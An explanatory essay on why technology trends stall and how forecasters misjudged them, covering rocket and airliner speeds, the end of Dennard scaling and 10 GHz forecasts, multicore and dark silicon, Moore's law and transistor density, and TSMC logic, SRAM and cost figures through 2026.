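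Stine extended the same curve further and predicted that people would travel at "near-infinite speeds by 1982", though he admitted that he had no idea how. Apollo 10's astronauts reached about 39,900 km/h in 1969, and no crew went faster for the rest of the century. Broderick (1996), in a mailing-list post, called Stine's forecasts "absurd hyper-predictions". But the forecasts for 1957 and 1982 came from the same curve, and a reader could not have told from the curve alone which one to trust.

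With good chemical fuel, a rocket's launch mass has to roughly double for every extra 3 km/s, which a curve of speed over time does not show. But the growth in speed probably ended because of a lack of demand before mass became the limit. Satellites need orbital speed, Moon missions need a little less than escape velocity, and no government wanted to pay to send people faster.

Jet records levelled off at about the same time. An American SR-71 spy plane set the official record for jets, about 3,530 km/h, in 1976, and nobody has beaten it. Heat made such planes difficult to build, but it wasn't an absolute limit, since the experimental X-15 rocket plane had flown twice as fast in 1967. Missiles and satellites had taken over much of the work that air forces once wanted faster planes to do.

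### Airliners and the price of speed

Airliner speeds stopped rising even earlier. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at 525 knots (about 970 km/h), while modern airliners cruise at 480 to 510 knots. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, aeronautics professor Mark Drela gives fuel economy as the main reason. Drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, so flying faster burns more fuel, and airlines and passengers chose not to pay for it.

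The earlier success of jets made this hard to foresee. In an undated Boeing paper, Romberg expected supersonic planes to carry most long-haul traffic. Airliner speeds had been flat for nearly a decade when Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, complained that engineers always imagined some natural barrier that would flatten the curve of progress, and had always been too cautious.

In *A New Phase in Aviation?*, Cockburn (1968) looked at the reasons for growth and made a better forecast. He noted that aircraft speeds had doubled every decade for over 50 years but argued that the factors behind this had changed, so forecasters needed "a new basis for prediction". He expected economics to decide how fast aircraft flew. He saw no imminent demand for hypersonic planes, which fly at more than about five times the speed of sound, and none has entered airline service.

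Cockburn still expected growing demand for supersonic flights on long international routes. He calculated that efficiency stayed roughly constant above high subsonic speeds, with a second peak around three times the speed of sound. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but airlines operated only 14 Concordes. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* reports that the remaining planes were said to be at least breaking even when airlines retired them in 2003, after a downturn in air travel and with high maintenance costs ahead. No supersonic airliner has replaced them.

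## The end of Dennard scaling

The clock speed of processors, the number of steps a chip takes each second, stopped growing around 2004 because the chips were getting too hot, whereas particle accelerators and airliners stopped improving mainly because of cost. Intel's PC processors had gone from 5 MHz (5 million steps a second) in 1979 to 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion), as Gruener reported in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. Their speed had doubled about every 2.6 years for 25 years. Two decades later, Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts.

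The growth had depended on Dennard scaling, a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. Under this rule, shrinking a transistor and its voltage together makes the transistor faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. Engineers kept shrinking transistors after 2004, but they could no longer lower the voltage to match.

### How the rule works

A transistor's gate is a small electrode on a thin layer of insulation. A voltage on the gate lets current flow through the silicon underneath. Switching the transistor means charging the gate, and the gate's capacitance is the charge this takes per volt.

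Suppose engineers divide every dimension of the transistor by k, including the thickness of the insulation, and divide the voltage by k as well. The electric field inside is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same and the transistor works as before. The rest follows in a few steps:

- Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulation. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
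- The current through the transistor also falls by k.
- The switching delay is proportional to capacitance × voltage / current. It falls by k, so the clock can run k times as fast.
- Dynamic power, the power used in switching, is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency. For each transistor this changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, so it falls by k².
- Each transistor takes up k² less area, so k² times as many fit on the chip. Power per unit of area therefore stays constant.

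Each new generation of chips typically used a k of about 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area. The table compares one such generation under the full rule with two cases in which the voltage stays fixed.

| Change in one generation (k = 1.4) | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, frequency rises | Voltage and frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
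| Frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× | 0.7× |
| Power per area | 1× | 2× | 1.4× |

Power per area would grow 32-fold over five generations if the voltage stayed fixed while the frequency rose. It would grow more than fivefold even if the frequency were fixed too.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. That is true if every transistor keeps switching at full speed. Transistor counts kept growing after Dennard scaling failed because designers could slow transistors down or leave some idle.

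### How chipmakers used it

Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, collects data on 790 processors from about 40 years. Supply voltage stayed at 5 volts through several generations of shrinking, because other electronic parts used 5 volts and heat was not yet a problem. When voltage started to fall in the 1990s, it fell only with the square root of transistor size. Keeping it higher than the rule required made the transistors faster but the chips hotter.

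Between Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 and the Pentium 4, which first went on sale in 2000, transistor dimensions shrank by a factor of 16 and clock speed rose 200-fold. Dennard's rule alone would have raised clock speed 16-fold, about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Much of the rest came from pipelining, in which designers split each instruction into short stages, as on an assembly line, so that the clock could run faster. The 80386 had two stages, and a 2004 version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speeds had risen only as fast as transistor speeds, processors would have been running at about 500 MHz in the early 2010s.

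Higher voltages and longer pipelines could raise clock speed only so far. Power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005, and would have risen about 200-fold if designers had not found ways to save power, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. Clock speed grew exponentially at a steady rate throughout, and only a plot of power showed that part of this growth could not last.

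### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, less voltage is left to drive the current, and the transistor slows down. Dennard's rule therefore requires the threshold to fall too.

But a transistor below its threshold is not completely off. Some electrons always have enough heat energy to get through, and the resulting leakage current depends exponentially on the threshold:

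leakage current ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage / S)

Here S is the reduction in threshold voltage that multiplies leakage by ten. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, S is at least 60 millivolts, and in practice between 60 and 100. This minimum depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller does not reduce it.

Cutting the threshold from 400 to 200 millivolts multiplies leakage by 100 if S is 100 millivolts, and by about 2,000 if S is 60. Dennard's rule ignores leakage. That was reasonable in the 1970s, when thresholds were high and leakage was a tiny part of a chip's power, but after enough halvings of the threshold, leakage was no longer negligible.

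Current also began to leak through the insulation. By 2004, some critical layers were only five or six atoms thick, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, a summary of a New York Times report. In *The Quest for More Processing Power, Part One*, De Gelas (2005) reports that the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 consumed up to 115 watts and that leakage accounted for 35–50% of the power.

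Chipmakers could accept more leakage, accept slower transistors or stop lowering the voltage. They mostly stopped lowering the voltage, which levelled off at around one volt.

### The 10 GHz forecasts

In December 2000, Intel expected to build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years that would have more than 400 million transistors and run on less than one volt (Bekker, 2000, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*). Six months later, Intel (2001) forecast speeds approaching 20 GHz by about 2007. In August 2001, an Intel executive said the Pentium 4's design alone should reach 10 GHz in its lifetime (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*).

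Anyone could have checked the first of these forecasts with the formula for dynamic power. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* listed Intel's figures for the future chip, which would have nearly ten times as many transistors as the Pentium 4 then on sale and a clock 6.7 times as fast as its 1.5 GHz. Lowering the voltage from 1.7 volts to one would have cut power by a factor of 2.9, and the lower capacitance of smaller transistors might have cut it by another factor of 2.6. The chip would still have used about nine times as much power as the Pentium 4, which used over 50 watts. Devoting most of the new transistors to memory, which uses far less power than logic, would have lowered this estimate, but it also leaves out leakage, which would have raised it.

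Intel's own engineers knew about the problem. In a February 2001 conference talk, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, senior Intel executive Patrick Gelsinger projected existing trends through 2008. He assumed that transistor counts and clock speeds would keep doubling every two years while voltage fell only slightly. Power consumption would then be "prohibitively large for any practical application", and he concluded that "business as usual" would not work (Gelsinger, 2001).

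Gelsinger ended the same paper by predicting that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. The predicted speed allowed for some slowdown, since doubling every two years from 1.5 GHz would have given 48 GHz. The forecast depended on somebody overcoming the limit he had correctly identified. By 2010 Intel was selling processors with over a billion transistors, but their clocks were still below 4 GHz.

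Past experience made this easier for an engineer in 2001 to believe. In 1989, Gelsinger and colleagues at Intel had extrapolated 20 years of data and predicted that processors would run at over 250 MHz in 2000. The real figure was six times higher. Clock speeds had also flattened in the mid-1980s, but they recovered after the industry moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses much less power.

In February 2002, Markoff reported in *The Increase in Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 GHz in the laboratory, when the fastest Pentium 4 on sale ran at 2.2 GHz. The industry had just found that it could shrink one crucial part of the transistor much faster than its roadmap had predicted two years earlier. This was progress, but it did nothing to solve the problem of leakage.

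Gordon Moore gave the clearest public warning a year later. The slides for his talk, *No Exponential Is Forever* (Moore, 2003), plotted leakage separately from the power used in switching. In Intel's *Keynote Transcript* (Moore, 2003), he called leakage "a steep exponential" and suspected that voltage could not go much below one volt. He also said that processor performance had grown about 50% a year since 1971 and showed "no sign of decelerating". Moore expected progress to fade gradually rather than stop abruptly, and admitted that he had often been wrong about limits.

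He was right about the voltage but wrong about clock speed, which stalled within two years. In May 2004, Intel abandoned two processors in development, including Tejas, the planned successor to the then-current Pentium 4. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributes the decision to problems with power and with making high-frequency chips. That October, Intel cancelled the already delayed 4 GHz Pentium 4 and moved engineers to chips with two processors (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). De Gelas says that Intel had expected the design to reach 5 GHz and its derivatives to come close to 10 GHz.

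A forecaster in 2001 could therefore have known what the limit was and that it would probably matter before 2008. It was harder to know whether engineers would find another way around it, as they had in the 1980s. Moore mentioned new insulating materials that cut one kind of leakage a hundredfold, and a new transistor shape that also reduced leakage. He said in 2003 that these would not be enough to contain power consumption, though they did keep transistors improving after Intel adopted them.

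### What slowed, and when

Thompson (2020), in conference slides, compared actual clock speeds with the old trend. Clock speeds rose from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002. At that rate, they would have reached about 270 GHz in 2018, but a typical chip that year had six processors running at 4 GHz.

IBM sold a 4.7 GHz processor, but the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) considered it more an exception than a new trend. The council found that chip power had also reached a plateau, and it attributed the stall in clock speeds mainly to the power needed for higher frequencies.

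Processor performance slowed more gradually. In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson (2019), who wrote the standard textbook on processor design, put growth at about 50% a year from 1986 to 2002. Thompson's slides break down the years around the slowdown:

| Period | Growth in processor performance per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% | 20 months |
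| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6 years |
| 2015–2018 | 4% | 18 years |

Performance kept growing after 2003 partly because processors did more work in each clock cycle. Danowitz and colleagues found that transistors were still getting faster, but that the industry had given up very long pipelines in favor of these designs. Thompson reports that growth in performance per dollar slowed from 48% a year in 1994–2004 to 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013.

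Energy efficiency had followed an even longer trend. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey measured how many computations a machine could do per kilowatt-hour when running at full speed. Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, reports that this number doubled every 1.6 years from the mid-1940s to about 2000. Electronic Design reports a more than ten-billion-fold gain in total. The trend therefore continued through the changes from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to microchips.

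After 2000, the doubling time for efficiency rose to 2.6 years, which Koomey attributes to the end of voltage reductions. At that rate, efficiency improves about 14-fold in a decade, compared with 76-fold at the earlier rate. A forecaster in 2000 who extrapolated from more than five decades of steady data would have overestimated efficiency in 2010 by a factor of about five.

Koomey (2015), in *Efficiency's brief reprieve*, expected roughly the new pace to continue until 2020. He also expected faster gains in "typical-use efficiency", which counts the power a computer uses while idle. Those gains matter more for laptops, most of which are idle much of the time, than for a supercomputer that runs at full load day and night.

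Supercomputers kept improving at the old rate for several more years. The Top500 list ranks the world's 500 fastest machines twice a year. In 2014 its organisers reported that the speed of the last-ranked machine had grown by about 90% a year from 1994 to 2008, but by only 55% a year since then.

The delay makes sense because a supercomputer's speed depends on both the number of processors and the speed of each. When each processor stopped getting much faster, builders could still add more of them, and chipmakers were starting to put several on every chip. This worked for a few years, so in 2007 the Top500 alone still showed no sign that one of the trend's main drivers had already failed. But more processors also meant higher costs and electricity bills.

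The date of the break depends on the metric. Koomey places it around 2000, clock speeds stopped rising in 2004, and Hennessy and Patterson say that Dennard scaling slowed significantly in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012. Hennessy and Patterson looked at power per area across generations of chips, which continued to benefit from small reductions in voltage. Clock speeds stopped rising earlier because chips already drew as much power as buyers could cool.

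### More processors on each chip

Multicore chips, which contain several complete processors called cores, were already available when clock speeds stalled. IBM had sold a dual-core server chip since 2001, and Gelsinger had recommended putting multiple processors on a chip in the same talk where he predicted 30 GHz.

He based the recommendation on Pollack's rule, an observation by the Intel engineer Fred Pollack that a processor's performance grows only with the square root of its area. Doubling a core's area makes it about 1.4 times as fast, while two cores of the original size can do up to twice the work. Data from Danowitz and colleagues support the rule, with performance rising as area to the power of 0.46.

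Multicore chips also save power when each core runs more slowly. If a core's frequency falls by 20% and its voltage can fall by 20% too, its dynamic power falls to 0.8³ of its original value, or about half. Two such cores use roughly the same power as one fast core and can do 1.6 times as much work. The saving shrinks as voltage approaches its lower limit.

The extra cores help only if the work can be divided among them. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the limit. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel and the rest must run step by step, then with N cores:

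speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

For a program that is 90% parallel, 64 cores give a speedup of about 9, and no number of cores can give more than 10. If only 1% of the work is serial, the formula gives a speedup of 39 on 64 cores. Hennessy and Patterson estimate the speedup at about 35 and point out that the chip still needs power for all 64 cores, so around 45% of the energy is wasted.

Faster clocks had sped up nearly every program without any change to its code. With multicore chips, programmers had to find the parallel work themselves, and some tasks have very little of it. Adding cores therefore continued the trend for some users, such as those running web servers and scientific simulations, while others saw much less improvement.

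### The dark silicon forecast

By 2011, researchers were discussing chips with 100 or even 1,000 cores. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues asked how long adding cores could keep making up for slower growth in clock speed. Dark silicon is the part of a chip that must stay off because there isn't enough power to run it (MIRI's interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, 2013).

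In the table of scaling cases, when voltage and frequency are fixed, each generation doubles the number of transistors but cuts the power each one uses by a factor of only about 1.4. yosefk's *The bright side of dark silicon* describes the same gap as twice the cores with only √2 times the energy efficiency. On a fixed power budget, a chip could run about 70% of its transistors at once after one generation and about half after two.

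Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues made a more detailed forecast by combining three models. The first projected the size, speed and power of transistors over five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres. The second used data from real processors to estimate the least power and area a core needs for a given level of performance. The third extended Amdahl's law to whole chips, accounting for memory and the behaviour of 12 benchmark programs. The share of each program that could run in parallel ranged from 75% to 99.99%.

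They then searched for the best possible chip in each generation. Starting with one core, they added more until the chip ran out of area, its cores drew more than 125 watts, or it stopped getting much faster. They repeated this for conventional processors and for chips resembling GPUs, with several arrangements of large and small cores.

Under the transistor projections in the industry's official roadmap, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. By 2024, the best designs would run the benchmarks 7.9 times as fast as a four-core chip from 2008. Doubling every generation would have made them 32 times as fast. The paper calls the shortfall "a nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the difference between the two speedups, and their ratio is about four.

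The roadmap's projections were very optimistic. They implied that a 3.06 GHz processor would reach 11.8 GHz by 2024, which repeated Intel's mistake from a decade earlier. The researchers also ran their models with more cautious projections, in which clock speed rose by only 34% by 2018. That would take the same processor to 4.1 GHz, close to the 4 GHz that Thompson gives for that year. Under the cautious projections, the average speedup over the five generations was only 3.5.

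The forecast for whole chips is harder to check because it assumed fixed power and area, and manufacturers did not keep to those limits. In 2024, AMD released a 192-core server processor rated at 500 watts. The study considered fewer than 64 cores typical for conventional designs, but AMD's processor also uses several times as much power as the study assumed. Buyers paid for better cooling and more electricity, much as they had when clock speeds were rising.

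In *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) disputed that any silicon had to stay dark. They argued that instead of switching cores off, a designer can run them all more slowly, which suits programs that spend much of their time waiting for memory.

Dark silicon can also be useful. yosefk argues that it makes chips with different kinds of cores inevitable, since a core that must be off much of the time may as well be specialised for a particular task. A phone's video decoder sits idle until someone plays a video, then decodes it with far less energy than a general-purpose core would use. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues noted that their model left out such specialised units, which later became central to AI processors.

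## Transistor density after simple shrinking ended

Transistor density kept rising for two decades after clock speeds stalled. Smaller features still accounted for most of the growth, but from the early 2000s engineers also needed new materials, new transistor shapes and a new light source. In 1975, Gordon Moore had predicted an earlier change in what drove the trend by splitting it into its parts, and later data show how well that method worked.

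### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore's first forecast, in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), was partly about cost. He explained that adding components to a chip makes each component cheaper, until the chip becomes so complex that too many copies are defective. At the time, components were cheapest on chips with about 50 of them. That number had roughly doubled each year, and he expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975.

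Moore had only a few data points, starting with a single transistor in 1959, but he also checked that his forecast of 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 was physically possible. At 1965 component sizes, they would fit into a quarter of a square inch. In 1975, the most complex chip he could find was a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the forecast. Because he had forecast that the number would double every year, chips were only a year behind after ten years.

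Annual doubling since 1959 had produced about 65,000-fold growth, which Moore (1975) split into three contributing factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*.

| Factor | Growth, 1959–1975 | Share of growth (log scale) | Moore's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20× | 27% | Same rate for several years |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32× | 31% | Same rate for the near future |
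| "Circuit and device cleverness" | 100× | 42% | At most another 4× |

Cleverness mostly meant wasting less space, for example by shrinking the gaps that isolate components. Moore calculated this factor by dividing total growth by the other two, so it also includes anything he failed to measure. But he had good reason to think this source of growth was running out, because the 1975 memory chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), in which the working parts sit side by side with almost no space between them.

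Without cleverness, the other two factors give 640-fold growth in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months. Moore rounded this to two years and expected the change to be complete by about 1980.

Twenty years later, Moore checked the forecast in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) and found that growth had slowed immediately. He had allowed five more years of fast growth because he knew that Intel was developing CCD memories with 4 and 16 times the capacity. This inside knowledge made the forecast worse, because Intel never sold the memories after radiation from the packaging material corrupted the stored data.

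The number of components grew roughly 2,000-fold from the 1975 chip to the 64-megabit memory chip that Moore expected to go on sale in 1995. Annual doubling would have given a million-fold increase. Moore's published forecast implies about 6,000-fold, while extending his trends for chip size and line width from 1975, with no delay, gives about 3,200-fold. Moore admitted that he would have done better to believe his own data. Line widths had stayed almost exactly on their old trend, and chip size had fallen slightly behind.

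This case was unusually well suited to decomposition. Wasted space cannot fall below zero, so Moore could estimate how much growth was left in that factor. Neither of the other two factors was near a limit, and he didn't have to predict a new driver. The two-year doubling then lasted much longer than the ten years he discussed. *Neuromorphic engineering* compares the 2,300 transistors of an early 1970s microprocessor with 200 billion in a modern GPU, which is about 26 doublings in a little over 50 years.

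### New materials, shapes and light

Once voltages stopped falling, shrinking a transistor no longer made it better in every way. The next few changes mainly kept smaller transistors worth making by keeping them fast enough and limiting how much current they leaked.

Strained silicon, which Intel introduced in 2003, made transistors faster. Slightly stretching or squeezing a silicon crystal lets charge move through it more easily, so the transistor carries more current at the same voltage. Manufacturers squeeze the silicon by placing silicon-germanium, whose atoms are further apart, on either side of the channel that carries the current.

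The next problem was leakage through the thin insulation under the gate. The gate's control over the channel depends on its capacitance:

capacitance per unit of area ∝ k / thickness of the insulation

Here k measures how strongly the insulating material responds to an electric field. It is about 4 for silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, and about 20 for hafnium-based materials. A hafnium layer can therefore be about five times as thick with the same capacitance, so far fewer electrons get through. Intel began selling chips with these high-k insulators in 2007.

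As channels got shorter, current also leaked underneath the gate, which could no longer shut off the whole channel from above. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin vertical fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. FinFETs leak less and work at lower voltages, and a tall fin carries more current without taking up more of the chip's surface. Intel began selling chips with FinFETs in 2012.

Printing the features was a separate problem. Chipmakers project a pattern of light onto the silicon, and the finest lines they can print in one exposure follow a simple formula:

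smallest line width ≈ 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In the 2000s, chipmakers used deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and lenses with a numerical aperture of 1.35. The narrowest lines they could print in a single exposure were about 36 nanometres wide. They made finer lines by exposing each layer several times, but every exposure added cost and had to line up with the others. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lowers the single-exposure limit to about 10 nanometres at a numerical aperture of 0.33.

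Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Chipmakers began using them for mass production around 2019, many years late. In 1995, Moore doubted that conventional optics could go below 180 nanometres, though he recalled that people had once said the same about 1,000. Engineers eventually got conventional optics down to about a fifth of his 180-nanometre limit.

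Moving to still shorter wavelengths may not help. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin explains that X-rays knock electrons loose in the material and blur the image. She reports that the head of the industry's roadmap expected this kind of printing to reach its limits around 2029.

FinFETs have now reached their own limit. *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) reports that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, chose to replace them in its 2-nanometre generation, N2. ("2-nanometre" is a marketing name, and no part of the transistor is that small.) In the new gate-all-around transistors, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets. The gate surrounds each sheet, so it controls leakage better. Designers can also vary the width of the sheets, whereas a FinFET must have a whole number of fins. Samsung started selling chips with gate-all-around transistors in 2022 but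 struggled with defects.

Engineers can also stack circuits. AMD began bonding extra memory on top of its processors in 2022. In June 2026, IBM announced a process that stacks transistors on top of each other. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* reports that the process fits 666 million transistors into a square millimetre and halves the area of logic circuits compared with IBM's 2-nanometre process.

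When transistors are stacked in layers, density no longer depends only on their size. Two layers double the number of transistors above each square millimetre, even if no transistor gets smaller. But the manufacturer still has to make both layers, so the cost per transistor may not fall. Heat from the lower layers is also harder to remove. Constantin nevertheless expected 3D designs and advanced packaging to raise density at least tenfold by 2030.

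### Did density grow in waves?

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, tested whether transistor density grew exponentially. They took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using data from Fairchild, where Moore worked in 1965, and then from Intel.

They first separated density from chip size. Transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the early years and every 25 months later, close to Moore's two forecasts. Density alone doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards, while chip area doubled every 8.3 years. Adding the later growth rate of density to that of area gives a doubling of transistors per chip every 25 months, matching the observed rate. About a quarter of the later growth in transistors per chip therefore came from making chips bigger.

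Burg and Ausubel compared three models of transistor density using a statistical score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Exponential growth with one change of rate scored −26, two successive S-curves scored −40 and six scored −46. In the six-curve model, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly changed for at least three. They tentatively link these waves of growth to particular inventions, including the silicon gate around 1971 and deep-ultraviolet printing in the 1990s.

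The scores make the evidence for six separate waves look stronger than it is. Burg and Ausubel began by searching the data for steep rises followed by flat stretches, and their six S-curves have 18 adjustable parameters for at most 55 annual data points. The flat stretches may also reflect Intel's business decisions, since a company can keep selling one generation of chips while it develops the next. Burg and Ausubel suggest that chipmakers need time to earn back their research spending.

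The two-curve model fit the old data well but forecast poorly. Its second curve levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, with a confidence interval of only about 9 to 11 million, but Nvidia's 2020 graphics chips had about 50 million. If density was near the predicted ceiling in 2013, continuing the 33-month doubling gives about 60 million in 2020. The exponential would therefore have made the better forecast, even though it had the worst score on the old data.

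Burg and Ausubel expected another wave, perhaps driven by demand from AI, to raise density above that ceiling. A speculative curve through the midpoints of the six waves suggested one or two more before density levelled off for good.

### How much research the trend needed

A steady growth rate can also hide a rapid increase in the effort behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how many researchers it takes to keep Moore's law going. They collected research spending from 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, and divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. They then defined research productivity as:

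research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip / effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor density grew at a constant 35% a year on a logarithmic scale, or doubled every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. The factor ranges from 8 to 26 for different ways of adding up the industry's research spending, and is about 350 for Intel alone, which was still a small company in 1971.

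Research effort grew 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed about 14% more effort than the one before. If effort had stopped growing in 2014 and later doublings had kept getting harder at this rate, the next five would have taken about 15 years instead of 10. Growth in research spending therefore helped drive the trend, although a graph of transistor counts does not show it.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The estimate leaves out research in other fields that chipmakers benefit from, such as optics and chemistry. If growth had already slowed by 2014, productivity fell further than Bloom and colleagues calculated.

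By 1995, Moore was worried about the cost of making chips. A typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost $12,000 when he co-founded Intel in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, a doubling about every three years. Capital costs were rising far faster than revenue, and Moore thought chipmakers could no longer make up the difference by cutting defects and using their equipment more fully. Sales were unlikely to grow any faster, since they were already outpacing the world economy. If that trend continued, he calculated, chips would make up 10% of world output by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He concluded that sales growth had to slow and that the pace of progress would increasingly depend on money.

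### Did roadmaps make the trend come true?

A new generation of chips needs printing machines, chemicals and design software from many companies at about the same time. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it is two years early and holds up everyone else if it is two years late. In the 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a roadmap that gave these companies a shared schedule.

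Moore's law may have been partly self-fulfilling, as Carver Mead thought. The Computer History Museum's *1965* says engineers were challenged to deliver yearly breakthroughs to keep up with it, and Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treat the doubling as a target. A shared target could explain why companies kept raising their research budgets as progress got harder.

But setting a target does not guarantee that research will meet it. Intel planned memory chips that would have continued annual doubling after 1975, but the doubling slowed anyway. More recently, the roadmap has changed to follow the technology. In 2021 it projected lines about 8 nanometres wide by 2028, but a later edition moved the date to 2033. That edition attributes the delay partly to better circuit layouts and packaging, which reduced the need for finer lines.

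### Logic, memory and cost in 2026

For decades, each new generation made logic circuits and on-chip memory smaller and also made transistors cheaper. These trends have now separated.

Logic is still getting denser, but more slowly. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* puts high-density logic in a 2-nanometre process at around 313 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC reports that a whole chip is at least 15% denser in N2 than in its 3-nanometre generation. A TSMC executive called this part of a "full node benefit", but a full generation once meant shrinking features to 0.7 times their previous width, which doubled density.

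TSMC's next major process, A14, is due in 2028. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts its chip density about 20% above N2's. A 20% gain over the three years between N2 and A14 would mean density doubles about every 11 years, close to the ten-year doubling that Kressel says the industry expects. That pace is far slower than Burg and Ausubel's 33-month doubling, and would make Constantin's tenfold increase depend almost entirely on stacking.

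TSMC is also improving chips without making transistors smaller. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) describes A16 as essentially an N2 process with the power wiring moved to the back of the chip. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC says the change makes chips up to 10% faster or cuts their power use by up to 20%, and that it mainly benefits large AI chips. The company expects to start making A16 in large volumes around the end of 2026.

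Static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside a processor, has hardly shrunk since 2020. The table combines cell sizes from *TSMC's 3nm Node* (Tom's Hardware), LaPedus, and *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (快科技, 2026).

| TSMC process | Start of production | Area of an SRAM cell (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | 0.021 |
| N3 | 2022 | 0.0199 |
| N3E | 2023 | 0.021 |
| N2 | 2025 | 0.021 |
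| A14 | 2028 (planned) | Below 0.017 |

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Designers had already packed these tightly and usually gave each transistor a single fin, so they generally couldn't save space by using fewer fins, as logic designers still could. Moore had seen the same problem in the 1975 memory chip, which left no room for cleverer design. Small random differences between the six transistors can also make a cell unreliable, and they matter more as transistors shrink.

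N2 still increased memory density by about 10%, to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. Its transistors leak less when off, so TSMC could connect 512 cells to each data line instead of 256. This reduced the share of the memory's area used by supporting circuits. A14 should make the cell itself smaller, but even a 19% reduction over eight years would mean that cell density was doubling only about every 26 years.

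Sources disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. SemiAnalysis calculated that one version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process raised density by about 56% and the cost of each silicon wafer by about 35%. Cost per transistor therefore fell by about 15%, the weakest improvement for a major process in over 50 years. Constantin cites data from the consultancy International Business Strategies, in which cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose.

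The type of chip may explain part of the disagreement. If SRAM takes up 40% of a chip and does not shrink, while the logic becomes 56% denser, the new chip needs 78% of the old area. With wafers 35% more expensive, it costs about 6% more to make. At the same logic density and wafer price, the new chip is cheaper only if SRAM took up less than about 28% of the old one. Wafer prices can also change for reasons unrelated to density. According to IT之家, they may rise by up to 20% in 2027, and a 20% rise would cancel a 20% gain in density.

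A detailed forecast of AI hardware from late 2021 underestimated the SRAM problem. It argued that transistor density had followed a steady trend for fifty years despite repeated predictions of its end, and that the industry's roadmap allowed for about 20 times as many transistors per unit area in graphics chips. The forecast treated DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, as a more likely short-term obstacle than transistor density, and listed several new kinds of memory that could replace it.

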